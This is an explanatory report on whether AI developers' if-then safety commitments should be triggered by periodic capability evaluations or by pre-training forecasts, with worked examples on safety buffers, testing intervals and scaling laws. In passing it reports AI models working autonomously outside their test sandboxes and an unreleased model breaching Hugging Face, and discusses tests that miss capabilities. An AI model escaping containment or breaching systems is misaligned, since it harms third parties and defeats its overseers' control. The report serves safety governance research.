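# Frequent Evaluation or Advance Forecasting as the Trigger for If-Then AI Commitments

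## What an if-then commitment is and when its condition can be checked

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer, or a rule from a regulator, of the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards are missing, training or release stops until they are ready. This form does not specify how to determine whether a model has capability X. A developer can test the model at set intervals during and after training, or predict before training starts what the finished model will be able to do. The two methods are prone to different errors.

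### An expert adviser for anyone who asks

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024), a primer published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest worked example. (Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and discloses that his spouse is the president of Anthropic, an AI company that adopted them early.) Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer of them would want to. A capable enough model could take the place of an expert by answering a novice's questions and diagnosing what had gone wrong from a photograph of the work so far.

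Karnofsky's X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He roughly specifies a person with a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above something like 10 percent. He calls this level a tripwire. This report uses the term "capability threshold" for the level of a dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

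Under the Y, the developer may deploy the model only when a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the model only when terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model. Training the model to refuse questions about weapons helps meet the first condition. But anyone who has the weights can undo that training, so it offers little protection once the weights leak.

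Nobody can test for this X directly. In the ideal experiment, researchers would give novices the model and some laboratory equipment, then count how many produced and released a weapon compared with a control group. Karnofsky describes more practical substitutes. Researchers can set participants laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. They can have a human expert play a future model over chat, see where the help matters most, and turn the transcripts into automatic tests. Or they can ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the usual method when he wrote.

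The simple tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on textbook questions is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but doing well on them doesn't show that it would. Some commitments therefore take effect at a test result below the threshold. That result is called the trigger level, and the distance between it and the threshold is the safety buffer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, also moved the burden of proof. If Anthropic could not show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. In practice, the condition became "if we cannot rule out X", which can be true well before X is, as Anthropic acknowledged in the policy.

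### Who has made such commitments

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and then went by the name ARC Evals, proposed if-then commitments in September 2023 under the label "responsible scaling policy". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* asks a developer to state which observations would make it unsafe to continue, what its current protections can handle, how it will catch early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue if they did not. It added a proviso on which much depends: "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

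Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) then urged all major AI companies to lay out "if-then" commitments to serve until regulation was complete. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to monitor how close their models come to those thresholds, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model.

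Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Not all twelve policies contain an if-then commitment in the full sense. METR finds capability thresholds in nine, and each of those nine also sets conditions for halting deployment, development or both. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a companion list, names six Seoul signatories that had published no safety framework at that point, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

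Companies keep revising these policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, including a February 2026 overhaul, the latest being Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI is rewriting its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026). Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of company frameworks, and at least one company has now reported meeting a condition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) declared that the company's model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards under OpenAI's framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them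 across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

### The life of one model

Two kinds of rule can connect the "if" to the "then". A forecast gate lets a training run start only if the finished model's predicted capabilities are below a threshold. This check relies on a prediction because there is no model to test yet. An evaluation gate lets training or release proceed only if tests of the model show that its capabilities are below a threshold.

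| Stage | What exists | Which gate can act |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No weights; only earlier models and their results | Forecast gate |
| Pre-training | Partly trained weights | Evaluation gate |
| Post-training | Weights that are still changing | Evaluation gate; a forecast gate before a large new run |
| Internal use | A model that employees use | Evaluation gate, before access widens |
| Release | A model in public use | Evaluation gate, before launch |
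| Later improvements | The same model with better tools, prompts or fine-tuning | Evaluation gate, on the improved version |

At the planning stage the developer has chips, data, a training method and no model. A forecast has to start from earlier models and extrapolate, and for that the developer needs to know how large a step the new run is. Hardware computation alone understates the step, because methods improve too. Effective compute corrects for this. It is training computation adjusted for better methods, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter piece from a group that studies trends in AI, gives the formula:

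effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose the last model took 1 unit of computation to train. The new run will use 2 units, and its method needs half as much computation as the old one for the same result, an efficiency gain of 2. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old method on 2 × 2 = 4 units, so the run counts as 4x.

The developer knows the first 2 from its hardware budget, but the second, the efficiency gain, is an estimate and often a poor one. If the true gain were 1.5 or 3, the same run would count as 3x or 6x. Epoch AI's error bars on the field's yearly efficiency gain run from about 1.1x to 300x. Its best guess is 10x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. The gain can also depend on the size of the run. In one comparison the newsletter cites, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times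 as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

So far, forecasts have had less consequential uses than stopping a training run. Karnofsky imagines a company that expects to reach a threshold in N years and hires its security staff accordingly. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for informal forecasts of how much test scores would rise with further training and elicitation before the next full round of tests. In the passages METR reproduces, OpenAI's framework uses forecasts to help decide whether a model needs assessment during development.

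Pre-training is the long first run, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. A thief could already steal the partly trained weights at this stage. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run. They can test a checkpoint from the halfway mark on a set of biology questions, for example, while training continues. Under version 2.2, Anthropic planned to track effective compute through pre-training by measuring performance on material such as coding and science. If the new model matched one that already required stronger security, and that security was not ready, training would pause. Here the developer observes effective compute, whereas the planner's 4x was a prediction of it. An observed rise of 4x means that the model performs as well as the baseline would with four times the training computation.

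A raw checkpoint is poorly suited to testing because it has had little or no training in following instructions or using tools. Testers use elicitation, which includes prompting, fine-tuning, tools and computing time, to bring out the most a model can do. For example, they might fine-tune a copy to stop refusing dangerous questions, because a refusal can get the same score as not knowing the answer.

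The next stage is post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks). It changes the model's capabilities again, and effective compute measures this change poorly. Anthropic had no better measure, so it counted six months of accumulated post-training improvements as grounds for a new full assessment. Post-training runs have also become large enough that a developer might put a single run on hold. The Free Press Journal reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

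Most developers use a model themselves before they sell it, so a check at the point of sale would come too late for some harms. In July 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then restructured its research systems, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access during the research stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development and release into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

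Many frameworks nonetheless concentrate their checks at release. Typically the developer evaluates the model's capabilities before adding safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk once they are in place, often with help from testers who try to break them. If the developer publishes the weights, release is the last checkpoint, because anyone can then remove the safeguards from a private copy.

If a model stays on the developer's servers, whether it meets the condition remains an open question after release. Better prompts, new tools and further fine-tuning can make the same weights more capable without a new pre-training run to alert the developer. Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, therefore calls for another evaluation at least every six months. OpenAI's framework treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities users may later draw from a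 model.

### Observation or prediction

Different safeguards are needed at different points in this sequence. In METR's bioweapons example, monitoring and restrictions on use must be ready before the developer deploys the model, but security against theft must be ready before it is safe to build the model. Tests before release can show in time whether monitoring and restrictions are needed. They work less well for security, because when a test finds the capability, the weights that needed protecting already exist. In that case, METR advises securing them as well as possible and building no more such models until security is adequate. A forecast could provide the warning before training begins, but it would be about a model that does not exist yet.

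Bengio and colleagues wanted research on better ways to draw out and assess capabilities, and on ways to predict them before training. This leaves open whether test results or forecasts should be the condition that decides whether a training run goes ahead. The answer depends on how long tests lag behind a model's capabilities, how much the tests miss, how wrong the forecasts are, and how harmful it would be to discover a threshold only after crossing it.

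## The case for testing at fixed intervals during and after training

The case for an evaluation gate is that it tests a model that already exists. A tester can ask the model to diagnose a failed laboratory protocol or copy itself onto a rented server, and observe what it does. People who expect catastrophe and people who expect very little can then look at the same result without first settling their disagreement about the future.

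### One rule for people who disagree

This is why METR thought its 2023 proposal could appeal both to supporters of a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. METR asked developers to "gate scaling on concrete evaluations and empirical observations". It used "scaling" to mean any way of making models more capable, including better tools and prompts.

Suppose one person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the next model could guide a novice to a bioweapon, and another thinks the chance is 1 percent. Under a forecast gate, they have to agree on which estimate to use, because the training run may go ahead on one and wait on the other. Under an evaluation gate, they can both sign a rule that stops the run if tests find the capability, without agreeing on how likely that is. The first person expects the rule to stop the run about half the time, and the second expects it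 to almost never do so. They still have to agree on which test to use and what result would stop the run. That is a narrower question, though people can disagree about it too.

Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, calls this "evaluation-gated scaling" and gives further reasons people should find it easy to accept. (He was a research scientist at Anthropic and helped draft its policy.) If large language models never reach a dangerous level, the rule never restricts them, so people who doubt that such models will lead to human-level AI have little to fear from it. Companies also give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, and the strictest conditions apply only to models nobody has built yet. Advocates of a pause presumably have some condition in mind for ending it, and Hubinger would have them write that condition into the rule.

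Several readers disputed how neutral such a rule is. One, defending the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months, argued that a pause should end only once developers have shown that continuing is safe. Under an evaluation gate, by contrast, training continues until somebody finds a danger. Another reader objected that the approach assumes that the next increase in scale carries only a trivial risk of extinction, and that models will set off the tests for a substantial period before they can cause a catastrophe.

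Hubinger granted that the first assumption was mostly built in and was happy to accept it. He would be very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial extinction risk, and he thought regulation was nowhere near ready to deal with one if it did. He called the second point tricky. In theory, there should be a capability level that is still safe and at which a test could detect approaching danger, but developers might fail to identify that level in advance. He therefore proposed running the tests throughout the next generation's training, to detect danger as early as possible, and limiting how far a developer may scale beyond the last model that tests had shown to be safe. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that governments could limit the growth of effective compute to reduce the risk of surprises.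 People who disagree about how likely the danger is can therefore support the same evaluation gate, as long as they agree that the danger will arrive gradually enough for a test to catch it.

They also have to trust the tests. Hubinger thinks that with fine-tuning and careful engineering, testers can reliably establish what a model could do if it tried, but that nobody yet knows how to establish what it would try to do. He also expects dangerous capabilities to rise together, so that a test for one gives warning of the rest. A reader replied that they would stop rising together once companies wanted to pass, because companies would suppress the particular capabilities being tested. That seems right for any rule that rewards a low score, and it is a reason not to rely on a short, fixed list of tests.

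METR was more cautious about the tests than Hubinger. A good test has to catch early signs of danger without frequent false alarms, and METR was not sure anyone could build one. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* worried that the demand for something concrete would push the field toward whatever it could already measure and lead people to overestimate how much they understood. Hubinger replied that he proposed using tests where they can be trusted and being explicit about where they cannot.

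METR also thought that writing down which capabilities it cannot yet handle would show a developer which protections to build first. The developer's experience with the tests could then inform industry standards, outside audits and regulation, which METR considered necessary because it did not expect voluntary commitments to contain the risk. An evaluation gate suits audits because an outsider with access to the model can rerun the test. An outsider can question a forecast's assumptions, but can check the forecast against the facts only once the model exists, long after the decision to start the run.

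### Anthropic's protocol of September 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set a schedule for testing and specified the consequences of each result, which makes the reasoning behind a fixed interval easy to follow. Anthropic has since replaced this protocol.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous capabilities but none likely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for the beginnings of self-replication.

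A model could qualify as ASL-3 even if it needed more post-training to reach the threshold, as long as that post-training cost less than 1 percent of the total training cost. Fine-tuning on that budget can almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals, so a model capable of helping with a weapon would still be ASL-3 even if it had been trained to refuse.

Each level came with rules for using the model and storing its weights. The storage rules meant the protocol had to cover training too, so Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's capabilities required stronger security than the company had in place.

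To know when that was, Anthropic committed to test for ASL-3 capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, even if that point fell in the middle of a training run. It also committed to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. (A later version of the policy stretched the three months to six.)

Some rounds could take little work, because testers might start with a simple multiple-choice test and go on to thorough ones only if the model did well. Anthropic promised to fine-tune the unfinished model before testing it in the middle of a training run, and it counted on the safety buffer to help cover what testers might still miss.

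### Thirty days to finish the tests

However often a developer tests, a model can cross a capability threshold between two rounds of tests and be trained past it before anyone notices. This is called overshoot. Anthropic tried to prevent it by making the safety buffer larger than the evaluation interval, which is the growth or time allowed between rounds. The interval was a 4x increase in effective compute. The buffer was 6x, so Anthropic aimed for its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of 6 in effective compute below the threshold.

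Call the trigger level T, so that the threshold lies at 6T. In the worst case, a model is just under T when testers examine it, and nothing goes off. By the next round it has grown by a factor of 4 and stands just under 4T. Now the tests go off, and the room left before the threshold is

6T / 4T = 1.5

To turn that factor into days, suppose that a training run adds effective compute evenly, at a rate of T every 15 days.

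| Day | Effective compute | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Just under T | A round of tests finds nothing |
| 60 | Just under 4T | The next round begins |
| 90 | 6T | The model reaches the threshold |

The testers have 30 days, from day 60 to day 90, to finish while training continues. If they need six weeks, the model crosses the threshold before they report. If the developer has enough hardware to train twice as fast, training reaches 4T on day 30 and 6T on day 45, which leaves the testers 15 days.

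Any underestimate of the model uses up the same margin. If a model performs on the tests as if it had half its real effective compute, it can pass one round at just under 2T and be close to 8T by the next, well past the threshold.

The 6x figure was itself an estimate. Anthropic had classed its current model as ASL-2 and had no ASL-3 model to measure against, so it could not check how far below the threshold its tests would trigger. This kind of evaluation gate therefore relies on a small forecast that a model at the trigger level needs at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. That is a much shorter extrapolation than predicting a whole training run from a plan, and the developer can correct it after each round of tests.

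In 2023 a reader asked Hubinger why the testing interval was 4x, and the exchange ends with that question. The reader accepted that proper testing takes substantial effort, but thought that at very large scales a factor of 4 "could hide a lot", and would have been very keen to know what a model with three times GPT-4's training compute could do. Under the 4x rule alone, such a model could go untested if the last round of testing had been at GPT-4's level.

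Anthropic's protocol doesn't derive its 4x interval either, and only gives the considerations on each side. Serious tests take a long time and probably require fine-tuning, which favors a wide interval, but the interval has to be narrower than the buffer. Within those limits, 4x looks like a judgment about how much testing the company could manage.

Anthropic expected that more dangerous levels might need tests at every 2x increase in effective compute. With the buffer still at 6x, the alarm would then come at 2T at the latest. In the example, that is day 30, which leaves 60 days for the tests instead of 30. Moving from 4x to 2x intervals also doubles the number of testing rounds, from three to six as effective compute grows 64-fold.

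### What Anthropic would do after an alarm

If a model reached the trigger level and the security for the next ASL was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and carry on training. If the security was not ready, the company would pause training and analyze how dangerous the model was. The protocol set out four possible findings:

- **2a: the tests were too sensitive.** The model turns out not to be close to the next level. Anthropic writes new tests, updates the policy and only then resumes training.
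- **2b: the model is close to the next level.** Training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- **2c: the model has already passed it.** Anthropic immediately locks down access to the weights. The chief executive and the head of information security, among others, meet at once to decide whether to delete them. The company then investigates and changes its policy, for example by testing more often.
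- **2d: a model already on sale is more capable than the tests had shown.** Anthropic stops offering it to new customers, checks existing uses for serious risks and, in an emergency, quickly adds the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers.

The schedule was meant to produce case 2b, in which the model has just reached the trigger level, is still somewhat below the threshold, and is held there while the security team catches up. In 2c the schedule has failed, and the only safeguards left are a lockdown or deletion. Case 2d relies on the buffer again. Anthropic thought that most models would not need withdrawing, because a model that had slipped through would probably still be below the real threshold. But if growth between tests has already used up most of the buffer, little remains to cover the testers' mistake.

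Commercial pressure would be strongest in 2a. A company that has stopped an expensive training run has to decide whether its own alarm was too sensitive, and it can resume sooner if it decides that it was. Anthropic had some checks against this pressure, all of them internal. Its board had to approve changes to the policy after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies, and the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

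Another objection, from a commenter on Hubinger's post, is that the protocol covers a model that reaches the next level early, but not one that jumps two levels at once or reaches the next level without detectable warning signs. The calculation based on T and 6T doesn't cover either case because it assumes that warning signs appear well before the danger.

### Forecasts that did not bind

The same protocol also called for Anthropic to forecast each new model's capabilities internally before the training run, including the likelihood that it would reach the next ASL. These forecasts were "not hard commitments" and were meant to inform people such as executives and the board about the company's risks. If security was not ready, the company had to delay the run after a test result at the trigger level, but not after a forecast that the next model would probably be ASL-3.

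According to its account of Claude 2, Anthropic committed to periodic tests because it could not tell how much larger a model would have to be to pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and it saw a real risk that the next generation would pose one. A developer with this uncertainty can still make useful forecasts. For example, a 30 percent chance of reaching ASL-3 is a good reason to hire security engineers early, but it is a poor basis for a rule about when to stop training, because the run might be harmless and a different forecaster might have said 5 percent.

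Anthropic took the same approach to defining the levels. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, since definitions written years ahead would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". It likened the process to building an airplane while flying it, which alarmed some readers. One argued that Anthropic could write lasting safety measures now, and that the hard part is writing ones that also let scaling continue.

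Two other leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also planned to use forecasts to guide their preparations and test results to make decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a December 2023 draft, test scores determined what the company could do with a model. It would not deploy a model that still scored above "medium" risk with safeguards in place, or further develop one that still scored above "high". Forecasts were meant to give the company lead time for safety and security work. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it intended to forecast when its models would reach dangerous levels "to inform our preparations".

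### The intervals other developers chose

The developers agreed on regular testing but not on how much effective compute could grow between rounds. OpenAI chose the narrowest interval. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes tests at least every 2x increase in effective compute, run on versions of the model fine-tuned for dangerous capabilities, both with and without safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes the company's wording as "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs".

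Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute increased sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. Naver, a South Korean technology company, aimed to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, and said the amount of computation could serve as an indicator of performance. Both companies described these intervals as aims, whereas Anthropic wrote that it would run its tests.

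| Developer | Early interval | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4x, and every 3 months | 4x, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements; rewritten in 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2x during training | Every frontier model planned for outside release, and major new agents, including internal ones |
| Google DeepMind | 6x, and every 3 months of fine-tuning | First outside release of each new frontier model, and later versions with a material gain in capability |
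| Naver | 3 months, or 6x if sooner | Still listed in December 2025 |

Whether a testing interval is short enough also depends on how far below the dangerous level the warning tests go off, as Google DeepMind's buffer shows. The company wanted to be confident that its tests would go off before a model came within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. If they go off exactly 6x below, a model can narrowly avoid setting them off in one round and reach the dangerous level by the next. In the example above, the next round would begin on day 90, the day the model reaches 6T. The testers would have no time unless the tests went off earlier than Google DeepMind required, or training stopped while the testers worked. However, Google DeepMind also stated its buffer in months of fine-tuning. Anthropic stated its buffer only in compute, even though it tested every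 three months because post-training could improve a model without more compute.

Google DeepMind also gave itself more options after an alarm. If its safeguards were not ready, it could pause development or introduce more precise tests and continue until those triggered an alarm. The second option might avoid an unnecessary pause, but it also means that the first alarm would not necessarily stop development.

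The later rules, most of which METR collected in its December 2025 survey, moved away from fixed multiples of compute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now tie their assessments mainly to events, such as a release or a large gain in capability. OpenAI also uses forecasts to help decide which models to assess during development, so forecasting has partly replaced the 2x rule. An event rule saves effort on models that have barely changed. But it doesn't limit how far a model can advance between two rounds of testing, so nobody can do the calculation that gave Anthropic's testers 30 days.

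Anthropic kept the 4x trigger through version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, then dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. One reader who returned to Hubinger's post at the start of 2025 already thought voluntary policies were unlikely to lead a company to pause on its own until it reached a reasonable level of safety. The reader thought the post's argument could be roughly right if regulators, ideally international ones, enforced the rule.

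Regulators have adopted some of the timetable. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that can depend on time, training compute or stage of development. They must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These provisions, as METR quotes them, set how often companies report but don't set a multiple of effective compute after which a company has to test.

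## The case for forecasting capabilities before training starts

An evaluation gate can stop a dangerous model only after a developer has at least partly trained it. By then, the developer has weights to protect and a large training bill to recover. A forecast gate applies before training starts, so if the predicted capabilities are too high, the developer can still build the safeguards first, train a smaller model, or not train at all.

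### Before there are weights to steal

Toby Shevlane and colleagues write in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that "the first line of defence" is to avoid training models capable and misaligned enough to pose an extreme risk. They also think that deliberately giving a model a dangerous capability, even to study it, can be comparable to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more dangerous. A developer who keeps training until a test detects a dangerous capability may unintentionally do something similar.

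Testing a dangerous model is itself risky. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions earlier models that had worked autonomously outside their sandboxes, the isolated systems meant to contain them during tests. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. A forecaster avoids the risk of testing the planned model by experimenting only on smaller or older ones.

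### Safeguards that take years to build

In 2023 Anthropic guessed that security for ASL-4, two levels above its models at the time, would take new research and "multiple years of advance planning". Stealing an ASL-4 model would have to be prohibitively expensive even for a government with help from many of the company's employees and the model itself. Anthropic stressed that it was too early to define these measures with any confidence. It didn't say how many years ASL-3 security would take to plan, but it expected the work to require substantial effort and investment, and thought the requirements might matter within a year or two.

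In the earlier example, Anthropic's testing schedule left 30 days between the alarm and the threshold. If the missing security takes two years to build, a developer with 30 days' warning would have to pause for about 23 months, while one with two years' warning might not have to pause.

In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), says that some developers reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean halting research and moving the whole team of 30 onto security. Painter also thinks it quite likely that developers will feel pressure to break their own red lines because a competitor has broken one. He attributes part of that pressure to dangerous capabilities arriving before the security is ready.

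He was defending if-then commitments in general, including those that depend on tests. He has found that companies that write them tend to hire security staff earlier, because managers realize that security could one day delay their next model.

A forecast made just before a training run brings the warning forward by months rather than years. Training a frontier model can take several months, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a proposal for regulating the most capable models. To get years of warning, a developer has to predict the capabilities of models two or three generations ahead, which is harder. The developer can use such a prediction for hiring and planning without making it binding. A binding forecast adds an incentive to prepare, because if the next run cannot start without the required security, the security team has a strong claim on money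 and staff while there is still time to use them.

### Before the money is spent

By 2024, the most capable models cost over $100 million to train, and the trend pointed to a $1 billion run by 2027, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing such models. The more a company has spent on a run, the more it gives up by stopping. Suppose a run costs $100 million and the company expects to earn $150 million from the finished model.

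| When the company cancels | Still to spend | Profit it gives up from that point |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | $100 million | $50 million |
| Halfway | $50 million | $100 million |
| After training | Nothing | $150 million |

These figures are for a company that ignores what it has already spent and considers only what it can still gain. A company that also wants to avoid wasting that money will feel more pressure to continue.

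Shevlane and colleagues advise developers not to assume that a training run will stay on schedule, to have other useful projects ready for idle chips, and to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about a release date. This would make it easier to stop under either kind of gate. Having other projects ready also helps with a weakness in the cost argument. Companies often pay for chips and data centers before they settle on a particular run, so a forecast gate comes too late to save that money, but the company can still use the chips for something else.

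### From computation to a test score

Forecasters usually begin with a scaling law, an empirical relation between the resources that go into training and the performance of the resulting model. The best-established scaling laws predict loss, which measures how badly a model does at its training task, such as predicting the next word of a text. In a simple form:

loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training computation, and researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. If b is about 0.046, every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 10 percent. A developer might train models on 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and measure losses of 3.0, 2.7 and 2.43. It could then predict a loss of about 2.19 for a run of 1,000 units before paying for it.

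But a loss of 2.19 doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Anderljung and colleagues and a later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), both point out that scaling laws predict loss well but individual abilities much less reliably.

One way to get closer to predicting a dangerous capability is to forecast in two steps. The first step is to predict a general capability score from the amount of computation. This score might combine the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests. The second step is to use the general score to predict the score on the dangerous task. An average over many benchmarks is less sensitive to the quirks of any one of them, so its relation to computation should be smoother. The second step can also draw on models from several developers, even if some used their computation more efficiently than others.

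*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes something close to the second step. It concerns harmful uplift, meaning how much more harm a person can do with a model than without it. Measuring uplift directly requires studies with human participants, which can take months to plan, run and analyze, while new models appear much faster. The proposal is to reuse studies of older models by fitting an equation of this form:

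U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight for how much that benchmark matters. If two benchmarks have weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and a new model scores 10 points higher on the first and 5 points higher on the second, the predicted uplift rises by 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 6 points. The useful benchmarks may differ between biology and hacking.

The equation still needs benchmark scores for the new model. To use it before training, a developer would have to put in predicted scores, and any error in those predictions would carry over into the equation's result.

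### Working through a forecast gate

The 4x run from the earlier example uses 2 units of computation and has an estimated efficiency gain of 2. The scores below are invented. The last column shows scores on a test of diagnosing failed laboratory protocols, and the developer has set its capability threshold at 75 percent.

| Model | Effective compute | General score | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
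| Oldest | 1/16 | 40 | 5% |
| Middle | 1/4 | 50 | 25% |
| Latest | 1 | 60 | 45% |
| Planned | 4 | 70, predicted | 65%, predicted |

In the fitted relation, each fourfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to the general score, and each of those points adds 2 points to the laboratory score. Real scores would scatter around such a line, and the line would have to flatten before it reached 100 percent.

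The planned run is another fourfold increase, and extrapolating to it gives a general score of 70 and a laboratory score of 65 percent, which is below the threshold.

The developer states its forecast as a range. If the efficiency gain could be from 1.5 to 3, the run counts as 3x to 6x, and the predicted laboratory score is 61 to 71 percent. The developer allows another 8 points either way for error in the second step, which widens the range to 53 to 79 percent.

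The developer compares the top of the range with the threshold. The best guess of 65 percent is safely below the 75 percent threshold, but the top of the range is not, so the run may not start as planned.

The developer could change the plan by cutting the run from 2 units of computation to 1.5, which would lower the top of the range to just under 75 percent. It could also finish the safeguards for a model above the threshold before training at full size, or postpone the run while it does more small experiments to narrow the range.

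Shevlane and colleagues list the smaller run as one response to worrying results from weaker models. They also suggest finding out why the capability appeared and changing the architecture, the data or the training tasks. For example, a developer might leave certain biological data out of the training set. They warn that such a change should address the underlying problem, not just lower scores on the available tests.

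Using the top of the range puts the burden of proof on the developer. The less it knows about its own method, the wider its range and the smaller the run it may start. This gives the developer a reason to invest in better forecasting, but it can also make the gate unworkable. Epoch AI estimates that the field's yearly efficiency gain might be as high as 50x. If the developer were as unsure of its own method, the planned run could count as anything up to 100x, and the top of the range would exceed 100 percent on the laboratory test. The gate would block the run almost regardless of the threshold. A developer should know its own method better than outsiders know the whole field, but the example shows how much the gate depends on that knowledge.

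A forecast gate also has to work for people who disagree about how close the danger is. They don't have to agree on a probability if the rule sets the forecasting method in advance, including which earlier models count, which curve to fit and how wide the forecast range should be, because both sides can then do the same calculation. They will still argue about the method, but they can do so before they know which training run it would stop.

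### Proposals to make forecasts binding

Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers predict dangerous capabilities before training so they could avoid them. Before each new run, a developer would experiment on small versions of the planned model and use the results to forecast its capabilities. Based on the forecast, it might schedule more frequent tests during training or start training only after meeting safety and security milestones. The second option is very close to a forecast gate, although the proposal doesn't specify what prediction would block a run.

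They regarded these practices as immature and placed them among the stricter standards that frontier models would probably need later. They also conceded that no rigorous method existed for reliably predicting whether a planned model would be dangerous. One option they gave for deciding which runs to regulate was to use computation as a rough proxy, with a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations.

Training compute is useful because a developer can calculate it from the planned design and the amount of training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that companies have strong financial reasons to get this estimate right, so they can use it to decide on precautions, such as stronger cybersecurity, before the run begins. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the compute threshold as methods improve.

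Others have gone further and proposed requiring permission for training. Shevlane and colleagues thought a risky run could eventually need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. *Certified Safe* proposes a scheme, modeled mainly on American aircraft certification, in which any planned run above a large computation threshold would need a training authorization. The application would include the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities would progress, and proof that the agreed security was in place. The regulator would then monitor training and require further tests before release.

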